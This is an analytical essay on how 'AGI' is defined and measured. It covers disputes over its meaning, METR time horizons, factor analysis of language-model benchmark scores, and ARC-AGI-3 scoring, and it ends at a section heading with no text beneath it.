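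Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X on December 22 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system must in practice specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. He found it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

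LeCun replied in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It takes universal intelligence to mean acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. It argues that humans can do neither, because their finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a "tiny sliver" of the possible problems.

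Much of this disagreement is about Majumdar's B. Hassabis allows unlimited time and memory, while LeCun allows only what people actually have. Whether a person can play superhuman chess, for example, depends on the time limit. With enough paper and time, a person could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and beat the world champion. But if the program examined a million positions per move and the person needed a minute for each, one move would take nearly two years.

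Each man also uses a standard that makes his conclusion too easy to reach. Hassabis relies on the brain being a universal computer, but an ordinary laptop can also run any program if it has enough memory and time, and nobody thinks this makes it generally intelligent. He would have to explain what also makes a brain a good learner. LeCun's side counts all possible problems equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. Nearly all of those problems have no pattern and can be "learned" only by memorising the answers. No system could do well by that count, so it can't show that humans are especially narrow.

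They disagree less about existing AI. Fortune (2026) reports that both men said at Davos in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. In a later article, The Decoder reports LeCun as saying that these models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training.

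### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. They say a good definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and reject well-known definitions of AGI on these grounds. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible because it requires strong performance in too many environments. *A Definition of AGI* is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general, and OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because the list of tasks keeps growing.

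Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists partly because resources are limited. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they think one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can help, though tasks can also interfere with each other. They also allow that a general system might match the specialists by containing specialised parts, in which case the difference is mostly whether those parts are combined in one system. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra already scores so high on FrontierMath that a specialised mathematics system has little room to score higher on it.

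SAI also needs a frame. The tasks outside human reach must have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues don't define, though they mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Anyone testing for SAI would have to choose a definition, and that choice would determine the tasks and their weights. "Speed" is also ambiguous. If one system learns a task from 10 examples in an hour and another learns it from 10,000 examples in a minute, which is faster depends on whether data or time is scarce.

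### How to write a benchmark and a claim

If Majumdar is right that every claim needs an index, a benchmark should come with a description of what it samples. For a test of following written instructions, one of Majumdar's examples, the designers would state what kinds of instructions it covers, where those instructions come from, how answers are scored between 0 and 1, and what resources the system may use, including its harness. A curated set of instructions would define a different kind of generality than instructions from real users. The description also needs a date, because what people want done changes over time.

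On this view, a claim of AGI would be much longer than the ones executives make. For an imaginary system, it might read: "The system does at least as well as the median practitioner on 90% of tasks drawn at random, weighted by hours, from a register of remote work done in 2026. It gets one attempt, eight hours and $50 of computing per task. In a sample of 738 tasks, it met this standard on 96%." This example includes the human comparison that Majumdar left out, because without it the claim would not be about AGI in the usual sense.

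Majumdar calls claims without an index "undefined", which is too strong for ordinary speech. People who say that a shop is nearby rarely add "relative to this house", and their listeners usually understand. But speakers and listeners often have different tasks in mind when they talk about "AGI". Majumdar also calls AGI forecasts that don't name a distribution "category errors". Khoja's forecast that a model will probably score above 95 on *A Definition of AGI* by the end of 2030 avoids this problem because it names the test.

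A precise claim is useful even to people whose work differs from the register. If the total variation distance between their tasks and the register is 0.2, and everything else is the same, the system's success rate for them is at most 20 percentage points lower, which in the example means at least 71%.

A claim can also cover many distributions at once, which Majumdar allows as long as the speaker says which ones. For GDPval's 44 occupations, a claim could cover every weighting that gives no occupation more than 5%. The least favourable of these puts 5% on each of the 20 occupations where the system does worst, so an evaluator can test the claim by averaging those 20 scores. If that average reaches the pass mark, the system passes under every weighting within the limit.

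## The view that AGI is a contested label to be dropped or governed

Majumdar asks anyone who claims AGI to state the tasks, weights and budget, but gives no reason to prefer one set over another. Other critics think the dispute is about that preference. Raising one's own children, for example, counts for nothing if tasks are weighted by wages, but for a great deal if they are weighted by hours. Measuring a system more carefully won't show which weighting is right, because each reflects a view of what matters. Companies also stand to gain or lose money depending on which definition is used. These critics conclude that people should either stop using the term or decide openly who gets to define it.

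### Essentially contested concepts

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested", meaning that evidence can't settle disputes about them. For example, two people may agree on every fact about how a country votes and how its courts work, yet disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about free elections and the other about citizens having an equal say. Neither is confused, but calling a country a democracy is praise as well as description, so each wants to use the word for the things they value.

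Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in "intelligence". Calling something intelligent is praise. The concept has many parts, such as memory and reasoning, which people can rank differently, and new cases can change how people use it. Rival camps also know that others use the word differently, and they exploit this. But Gallie also required rivals to recognise a shared exemplar, a model case they all claim to follow. The obvious candidate is the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the only existing example of general intelligence, while LeCun denies that it is general at all. Aguilera Briones doesn't settle whether this condition holds, and relies only on the weaker prediction that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the argument by itself.

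People keep arguing over what "AGI" means partly because the word brings prestige and investment. If it were merely ambiguous, like "bank", whose true meaning nobody argues over, one camp could say "efficient learner" instead, another could say "replacement for workers", and the argument would stop.

Disagreement of this kind can be useful. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite an argument that disputes about "privacy" help the concept adapt to new technology. They object to the term "AGI" because its familiarity hides the disagreement and makes people think they share a goal.

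### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a vague goal makes bad research hard to expose, because if nobody has specified what AGI would look like, no result can show that a project has failed to get closer to it. Loose wording also makes findings sound more significant than they are. For example, one group of researchers took a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests the human faculty.

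The word "general" is itself ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of it in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of inputs and success on data not used in training. A developer who promises a general system can also put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Generality also makes testing harder, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a product meant for everything doesn't have.

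They also accuse some definitions, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, of presenting value judgments as technical facts. This criticism is partly fair. Legg and Hutter argue openly for favouring simple environments, but they treat the choice as a matter of sound reasoning, not as a view about which abilities are worth having.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, with computing power spread more evenly among them and more people involved in choosing them. They can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the mistakes. But they think AGI appeals to people mainly as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people now attach too many hopes and fears to the word for a careful definition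 to control.

If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as contested as AGI and harder to measure. They suggest democratic procedures for handling disagreements about it, but similar procedures could be used to choose a definition of AGI. They also give no evidence that research goes better when nobody talks about AGI. Researchers chased benchmark records before the term became popular and would probably keep doing so without it.

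Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to AGI as a milestone rather than as a goal. *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) contrasts it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because nobody could doubt the explosion and because it changed the world at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would be disputed and its effects gradual. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, for example, some commentators called it AGI while others saw marginal improvements. Even a very capable system changes the economy only as firms build products around it, train their staff and reorganise, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

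They find a flaw in each of the usual kinds of definition. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world, not a system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on humans. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe those workings, and machines can pass substitute tests, such as the Turing test, without having the qualities the tests were meant to detect. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful.

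Morris and colleagues would answer the first objection by asking what a system could do if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build a realistic enough test of that. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which appeared after their essay, are attempts at such a test. Their opposite results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the doubt was reasonable.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless call capability "an intrinsic property of an AI system". They contrast it with power, which depends on what people allow a system to do. An AI that can design drugs, for instance, can't make any until someone gives it a laboratory. So a person can believe capability belongs to the system itself and still think the label "AGI" is useless.

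They go too far in saying that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for business, since some rights in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft depended on such a declaration. But those consequences came from the contract, so the example doesn't contradict their narrower claim that no level of ability has sudden effects of its own. They allow one possible exception, AI that brings abrupt change by speeding up AI research. They want early warning of this but say definitions of AGI don't capture it.

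### Measuring progress without the label

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks abilities relevant to AI research without asking whether any system is an AGI. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

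p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where

- p is the model's chance of success
- t is the time the task takes a person
- h is the model's time horizon
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, p is 0.5. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't describe how long the model works.

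In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are also improving at work that is hard to score, but they remain weaker at it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

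METR avoids the label but still has to choose the tasks, the people and the 50% success mark. With β at 1, raising the mark to 80% would cut a 27-hour horizon to under seven hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were unrealistic, and METR itself acknowledges that a computer could score all of them and that none involved working with or against other agents. The estimates can also be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

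Results from everyday research work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on internal research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's curve, with β at 1, a 27-hour horizon would mean 90% success on three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the agents differ and OpenAI estimated the human times. Success also varied by task type, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

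Hours have an advantage over ordinary benchmark scores because they have a meaning outside the test. Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that such scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small step in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. But a model whose horizon doubles from one day to two hasn't necessarily become twice as able, because a two-day task may mostly be more of the same work.

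Critics of the time horizon can propose changes, such as different tasks or a different pass mark, and METR can rerun the test. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, a change Kapoor welcomed. Changing the test in this way would not settle a dispute about whether 27 hours is "AGI".

### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

Aguilera Briones would keep the term but control how institutions use it. The proposed framework assesses whether a definition could settle a public claim that a system is an AGI. It rates definitions low, partial or high on five criteria:

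| Definition | Has a workable test | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
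| Chollet's efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones wrote the first definition by combining common formulations. The framework is meant to expose disagreements, so it leaves out a total score, which would hide them.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can revise it. It records a company's financial interest without lowering the ratings, because an interested company can still write a good definition. According to the audit, a company with a financial interest wrote the definition in OpenAI's charter, nobody has the job of certifying AGI, and outsiders cannot appeal. ARC Prize does better, with a public competition and numbered versions of its tests, though the people who design the tasks still control them.

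The audit is meant especially for governments that use definitions they didn't write. According to Aguilera Briones, 19 Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global investment in AI. These countries are unlikely to write the standard tests, but they could develop the expertise to challenge those tests and refuse revisions that don't suit them.

The framework also helps explain why Aguilera Briones's test claim held only under definitions that count performance at tasks. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Its measure of success comes from those definitions, under which outperforming people at enough separate tasks is sufficient, but its comparison group comes from the psychologists' approach, which requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole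 range of mental abilities. A supporter could reply that this wider requirement is too strict. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, and thinks supporters should make it openly.

Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Some ratings are debatable. For example, *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for having a workable test, although it sets no fixed questions and leaves many items to the grader's judgement. Another rater could reasonably have chosen "partial". Aguilera Briones published the scoring rules so that others could repeat the exercise, and disclosed a professional interest in its success.

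### The case for a shared threshold

Laws and contracts often need a sharp line where there is no natural one. People disagree about what maturity is, and nobody becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed age of majority lets shops and courts decide whom to treat as an adult. A shared definition of AGI could be useful in the same way. It could also let countries rely on each other's audits and spare small countries the cost of writing their own standards. Aguilera Briones accepts this last argument as long as those countries can contest the definition.

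In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of *Levels of AGI*, defends that paper's definition as practical and empirical. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in the same article that policies mentioning AGI could apply differently depending on the definition, and another computer scientist, Pei Wang, says that no regulation could fit every definition. This gives lawmakers equal reason to choose one definition or to leave the term out and name the specific ability that worries them.

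A single threshold may also fail to serve every purpose. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures should take effect early and tolerate false alarms, while one meant to settle claims should not. Microsoft and OpenAI had strong reasons to find a workable threshold for their contract, but in 2026 they replaced the threshold with fixed dates. They didn't explain why, so the change is only weak evidence that the threshold had failed, but it shows that companies can plan without one.

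The best argument against giving up on definitions is that people who disagree about a concept can still recognise that some definitions of it are worse than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed judging a precise replacement for an everyday concept by its similarity to the original, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. Biologists improved on the everyday word "fish" when they excluded whales, because the narrower category supports many more true generalisations. By Carnap's standards, $100 billion in profit is a poor definition of AGI because it is exact but has little similarity to the ordinary idea. People can agree to reject it even if they disagree about whether learning matters more than finished work.

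## Do AI models have one general ability that tests can measure?

Evidence can answer some of the factual questions behind definitions of "AGI", even if it can't settle what the term should mean. One is whether a model that does better at law also tends to do better at coding, physics and everything else. If so, almost any good set of tests should rank models in much the same order; otherwise, a single verdict on a system depends on which tests someone picks.

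### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Law | Coding | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Law scores correlate at 0.9 with both coding and physics scores, and coding correlates with physics at 0.8. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis can summarize each model's scores as one number, chosen to account for as much as possible of the variance, meaning the differences between the models' scores. Here that number is close to the model's average score and explains 91% of the variance. Statisticians call the dimension it measures a general factor when every test counts positively towards it.

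The other 9% still matters when comparing closely matched models. D and E are far ahead of A and B on everything, but E is better than D at law and coding and worse at physics.

The percentage also depends on the number of tests. The first component of three unrelated tests would explain a third of the variance, while for 20 unrelated tests it would explain only 5%. So 50% on a large set of tests can be more striking than 60% on a small one.

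A general factor doesn't show how able the models are. If every score in the table dropped by 20 points, the correlations would stay the same. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) discusses a proposal to use "AGI" for the pattern of positive correlations, however high or low the scores are. Under that definition, even weak models could have AGI, which is far from what most people mean by the term.

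A general factor also does not show that a single ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores could correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there were 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test used 60 of them at random, any two tests would share about 36 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.6, although no skill would be general. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) therefore separates the statistical pattern, which is easy to establish, from the claim that one capacity causes it.

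### One large factor and several small ones

Early studies seemed to disagree on whether AI models have one general ability. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. They concluded that these models' abilities are "not monolithic". Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto also found that one dimension explained most of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

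The conflict is smaller than it looks. The correlations between the three factors in the 2023 study range from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as it does in some theories of human intelligence. The study's method also divided the shared variance among the three factors instead of assigning as much as possible to the first. The study covered only 29 models, and the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

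Studies from 2026 mostly find one large factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor is enough to summarise ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in its data, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

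| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

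In people, the general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the figure is higher for models. Models don't get tired or distracted, so they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores more reliable. The tests were also more alike than a full set of human intelligence tests, and none measured spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own figure of 75% partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

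Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built an index on the assumption that one number is enough. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The formula, in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where

- C is the model's capability
- D is the benchmark's difficulty
- α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

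When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The model with the higher C is predicted to score higher on every benchmark, so any reversal, like the one between models D and E in physics, counts as a prediction error.

Some of these errors have a pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance in scores across a varied set of benchmarks. A second component is only slightly larger than chance would produce. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

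Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by removing the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that the general factor hides specialised abilities. But the method alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because the five tests count almost equally towards the first component and each model's five remainders must therefore add up to about zero. The two clearly positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are better evidence of specialised abilities.

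Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group has only four models. When Krakauer added models to a single pool in order of release, the share ended at 93%.

### Size, release dates and training for the same tests

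A general factor could reflect large differences in size between models. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built to the same recipe, each tenfold increase in training computation raises the first component by about the same amount. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. On a straight-line fit, parameter count therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in general ability. The amount and quality of training data probably account for some of the rest.

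Kearns used a statistical model in which size affects an AI model's abilities, and those abilities affect its test scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on tests left out of the analysis better than an approach like Ruan and colleagues' did.

The influence of size doesn't rule out a general ability. Bigger models might do better because one ability grows with size, or because they have room for more separate skills. In the second case, a bigger model could do better at both chemistry and Roman history without having one ability that helps with both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare models of the same size and age.

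Krakauer did part of this by subtracting the score that a straight-line trend would predict for each model's release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, so the factor doesn't just reflect newer models being better. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

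Many models are also near-copies of each other, so they are not independent cases. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many were modified versions of a few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to reduce this problem. Their results were much the same in two larger samples, which suggests that near-copies didn't create the factor, though models with different names can still derive from the same model.

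Developers could also produce a general factor by working on everything at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers pay for that work.

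Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models of the time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. By May 2026 the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports mathematics scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 that are within one point of their general index scores, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The narrower gap fits either world, since Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics.

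The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues gives a clearer sign of separate abilities. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling, which is predicting raw text (−0.50). If everything depended on one ability, the same training should not be associated with better results on one and worse results on the other. The evidence is limited because the models also differed in other ways, and most people don't use chatbots to predict raw text.

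All these studies compare models with one another, so they can't show what happens inside any one of them. Among cars, for example, top speed, comfort and stereo quality probably rise together because expensive cars have more of each. But no single part of a car produces all three, and upgrading the stereo won't make the car faster. The equivalent of upgrading the stereo in AI is to train a model on one skill and see whether unrelated skills improve.

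### Predicting results on unseen tasks

If a measured ability predicts results that played no part in measuring it, it probably reflects something about the model that carries over from task to task. Such a prediction is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing results, because it can turn out to be wrong, whereas researchers can fit almost any table of scores if they use enough factors. Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, using ordinary benchmarks and the results of much weaker models.

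Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the abilities behind a leaderboard with six benchmarks. They tested predictions of answers left out of the analysis using the AUC, the chance that a question the model answered correctly had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. One general factor reached an AUC of 0.90. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark reached 0.95, and they preferred this structure. But six unrelated factors with no general factor also reached 0.95. The general factor helps explain why scores on different benchmarks agree, but it adds little to predictions within a benchmark whose own factor is known.

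A harder test is to predict results on benchmarks that were not used in developing the method. Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2026) do this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. A written guide describes each level from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with examples. GPT-4o applied the guide to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

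The researchers then find a model's ability on each scale. For logical reasoning, they take questions on which no other demand is higher than the logical one, and plot the model's success rate against the level of logical demand. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

In an example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4. Someone comparing only averages would expect it to succeed, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

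Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the ratings of the questions and the model's past results. The predictors' average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on unseen ones. A prediction based only on a model's average score would give every question the same chance of success, for an AUC of 0.5.

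The ability this method measures also doesn't depend on the mix of questions in a test. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Zhou and colleagues report that a version of Llama 3.1 got 62% of a set of natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. A model's ability doesn't depend on the other models in the study either, whereas adding models to a factor analysis can change the factors.

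This is good evidence that models have abilities that carry over to new tasks, as the intrinsic view requires. It is much weaker evidence for a single ability. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller subsets of their scales predicted less well than all 18.

The results have limits too. The predictors also used features such as the length and unfamiliarity of a question, so the AUC figures don't measure how well the ability scales predict on their own. All the questions were in text, few were at level 5 or above, and the strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. Zhou and colleagues say that the scales will have to extend upwards as AI improves.

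### Whether an item measures the same thing in people and machines

AGI is usually defined by comparison with people, so a scale that works among models is not enough. Psychologists ask whether a test item has measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting it right, whichever group they belong to. For people and machines the condition is

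P(correct | ability θ, person) = P(correct | ability θ, machine)

at every level of ability θ.

Suppose some people and some models reason equally well, but 80% of the people and only 30% of the models solve a puzzle shown as a picture. The puzzle isn't invariant, perhaps because the models have trouble seeing the picture, as they seem to with Raven's matrices. Adding more puzzles like it to a test will make the models look worse at reasoning, and removing them will make the models look better.

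To check whether a test item favours people or models, researchers can match people and models by their scores on the rest of the test and compare how often each group gets the item right. This works if only a few items are faulty. If most of the test favours one group, the scores used for matching will be wrong too.

A single scale may not work for both people and models, because they find different tasks hard. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's formula cannot fit both patterns, because whoever has the higher C should do better on both kinds of test. Epoch AI says that its index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people.

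Invariance can also fail between two models. If one model saw a question and its answer during training, the question may test that model's memory but another model's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues try to account for this by rating how unusual each question is, since a common question is more likely to have appeared in the training data.

They also chose scales that make sense for both people and machines. In the preprint, they say that working memory and processing speed are useful concepts in human psychology but reveal little about AI. *A Definition of AGI* gives similar abilities 20 of its 100 points. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses the same method, compares the problem to testing children and adults, who also need different tests. But even if people and GPT-4o agree that a question belongs at level 4, that doesn't show it is equally hard for a person and a machine. People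 would have to answer the questions too.

### Results that would favour each view

The case for a single ability would be much stronger if scores on unlike tests stayed closely correlated among models of the same size and age from different developers. It would also help if training in one area improved performance in unrelated areas, and if a single score predicted results on new kinds of task as well as a full profile of scores did. The frame-dependent view would be stronger if the correlations largely disappeared among such models, or if the models' ranking changed with each new kind of test.

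Epoch AI suggests trying an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and seeing whether the scores follow the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would make the general dimension look weaker than it is.

The result could also be mixed, with several stable abilities that each predict performance on new tasks. These would be properties of the system, but whether they amount to general intelligence would depend on which abilities the definition requires. Even if all AI models differed on a single dimension, nobody could locate the human level on it without test items that measure the same thing in people and AI models.

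## Does a score belong to the model or to the test set-up?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, playing the same games. Both numbers can be right if a score describes a model and its harness together, but at most one can be right if general intelligence is a property of the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test case for this question because several groups have run the same models on it in different set-ups.

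### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games that ARC Prize's studio made for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

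The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games test:

- exploration, or trying things out to get information
- modelling, or working out rules that predict what will happen next
- goal-setting, or deciding what to aim for without being told
- planning and execution, or finding actions that reach the goal and changing course when something unexpected happens.

The designers avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and other agents. They published 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model. The last 55 are for a competition, and only a few people have access to them.

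### Scoring by actions

For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h, from people playing the game for the first time. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves. (The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but the formula as printed squares the cap and allows 132%.)

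Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 67%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those four, it gets 17%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

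To save money, ARC Prize stops a run when the system has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn almost nothing anyway. But players reach the levels in order, so a system stopped on one level also loses all the later ones. Suppose that in the five-level game a system needs six times the human number of actions on level 2 and matches the human number on every other level. It would score 7% with this rule and 87% without it.

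### What the official harness threw away

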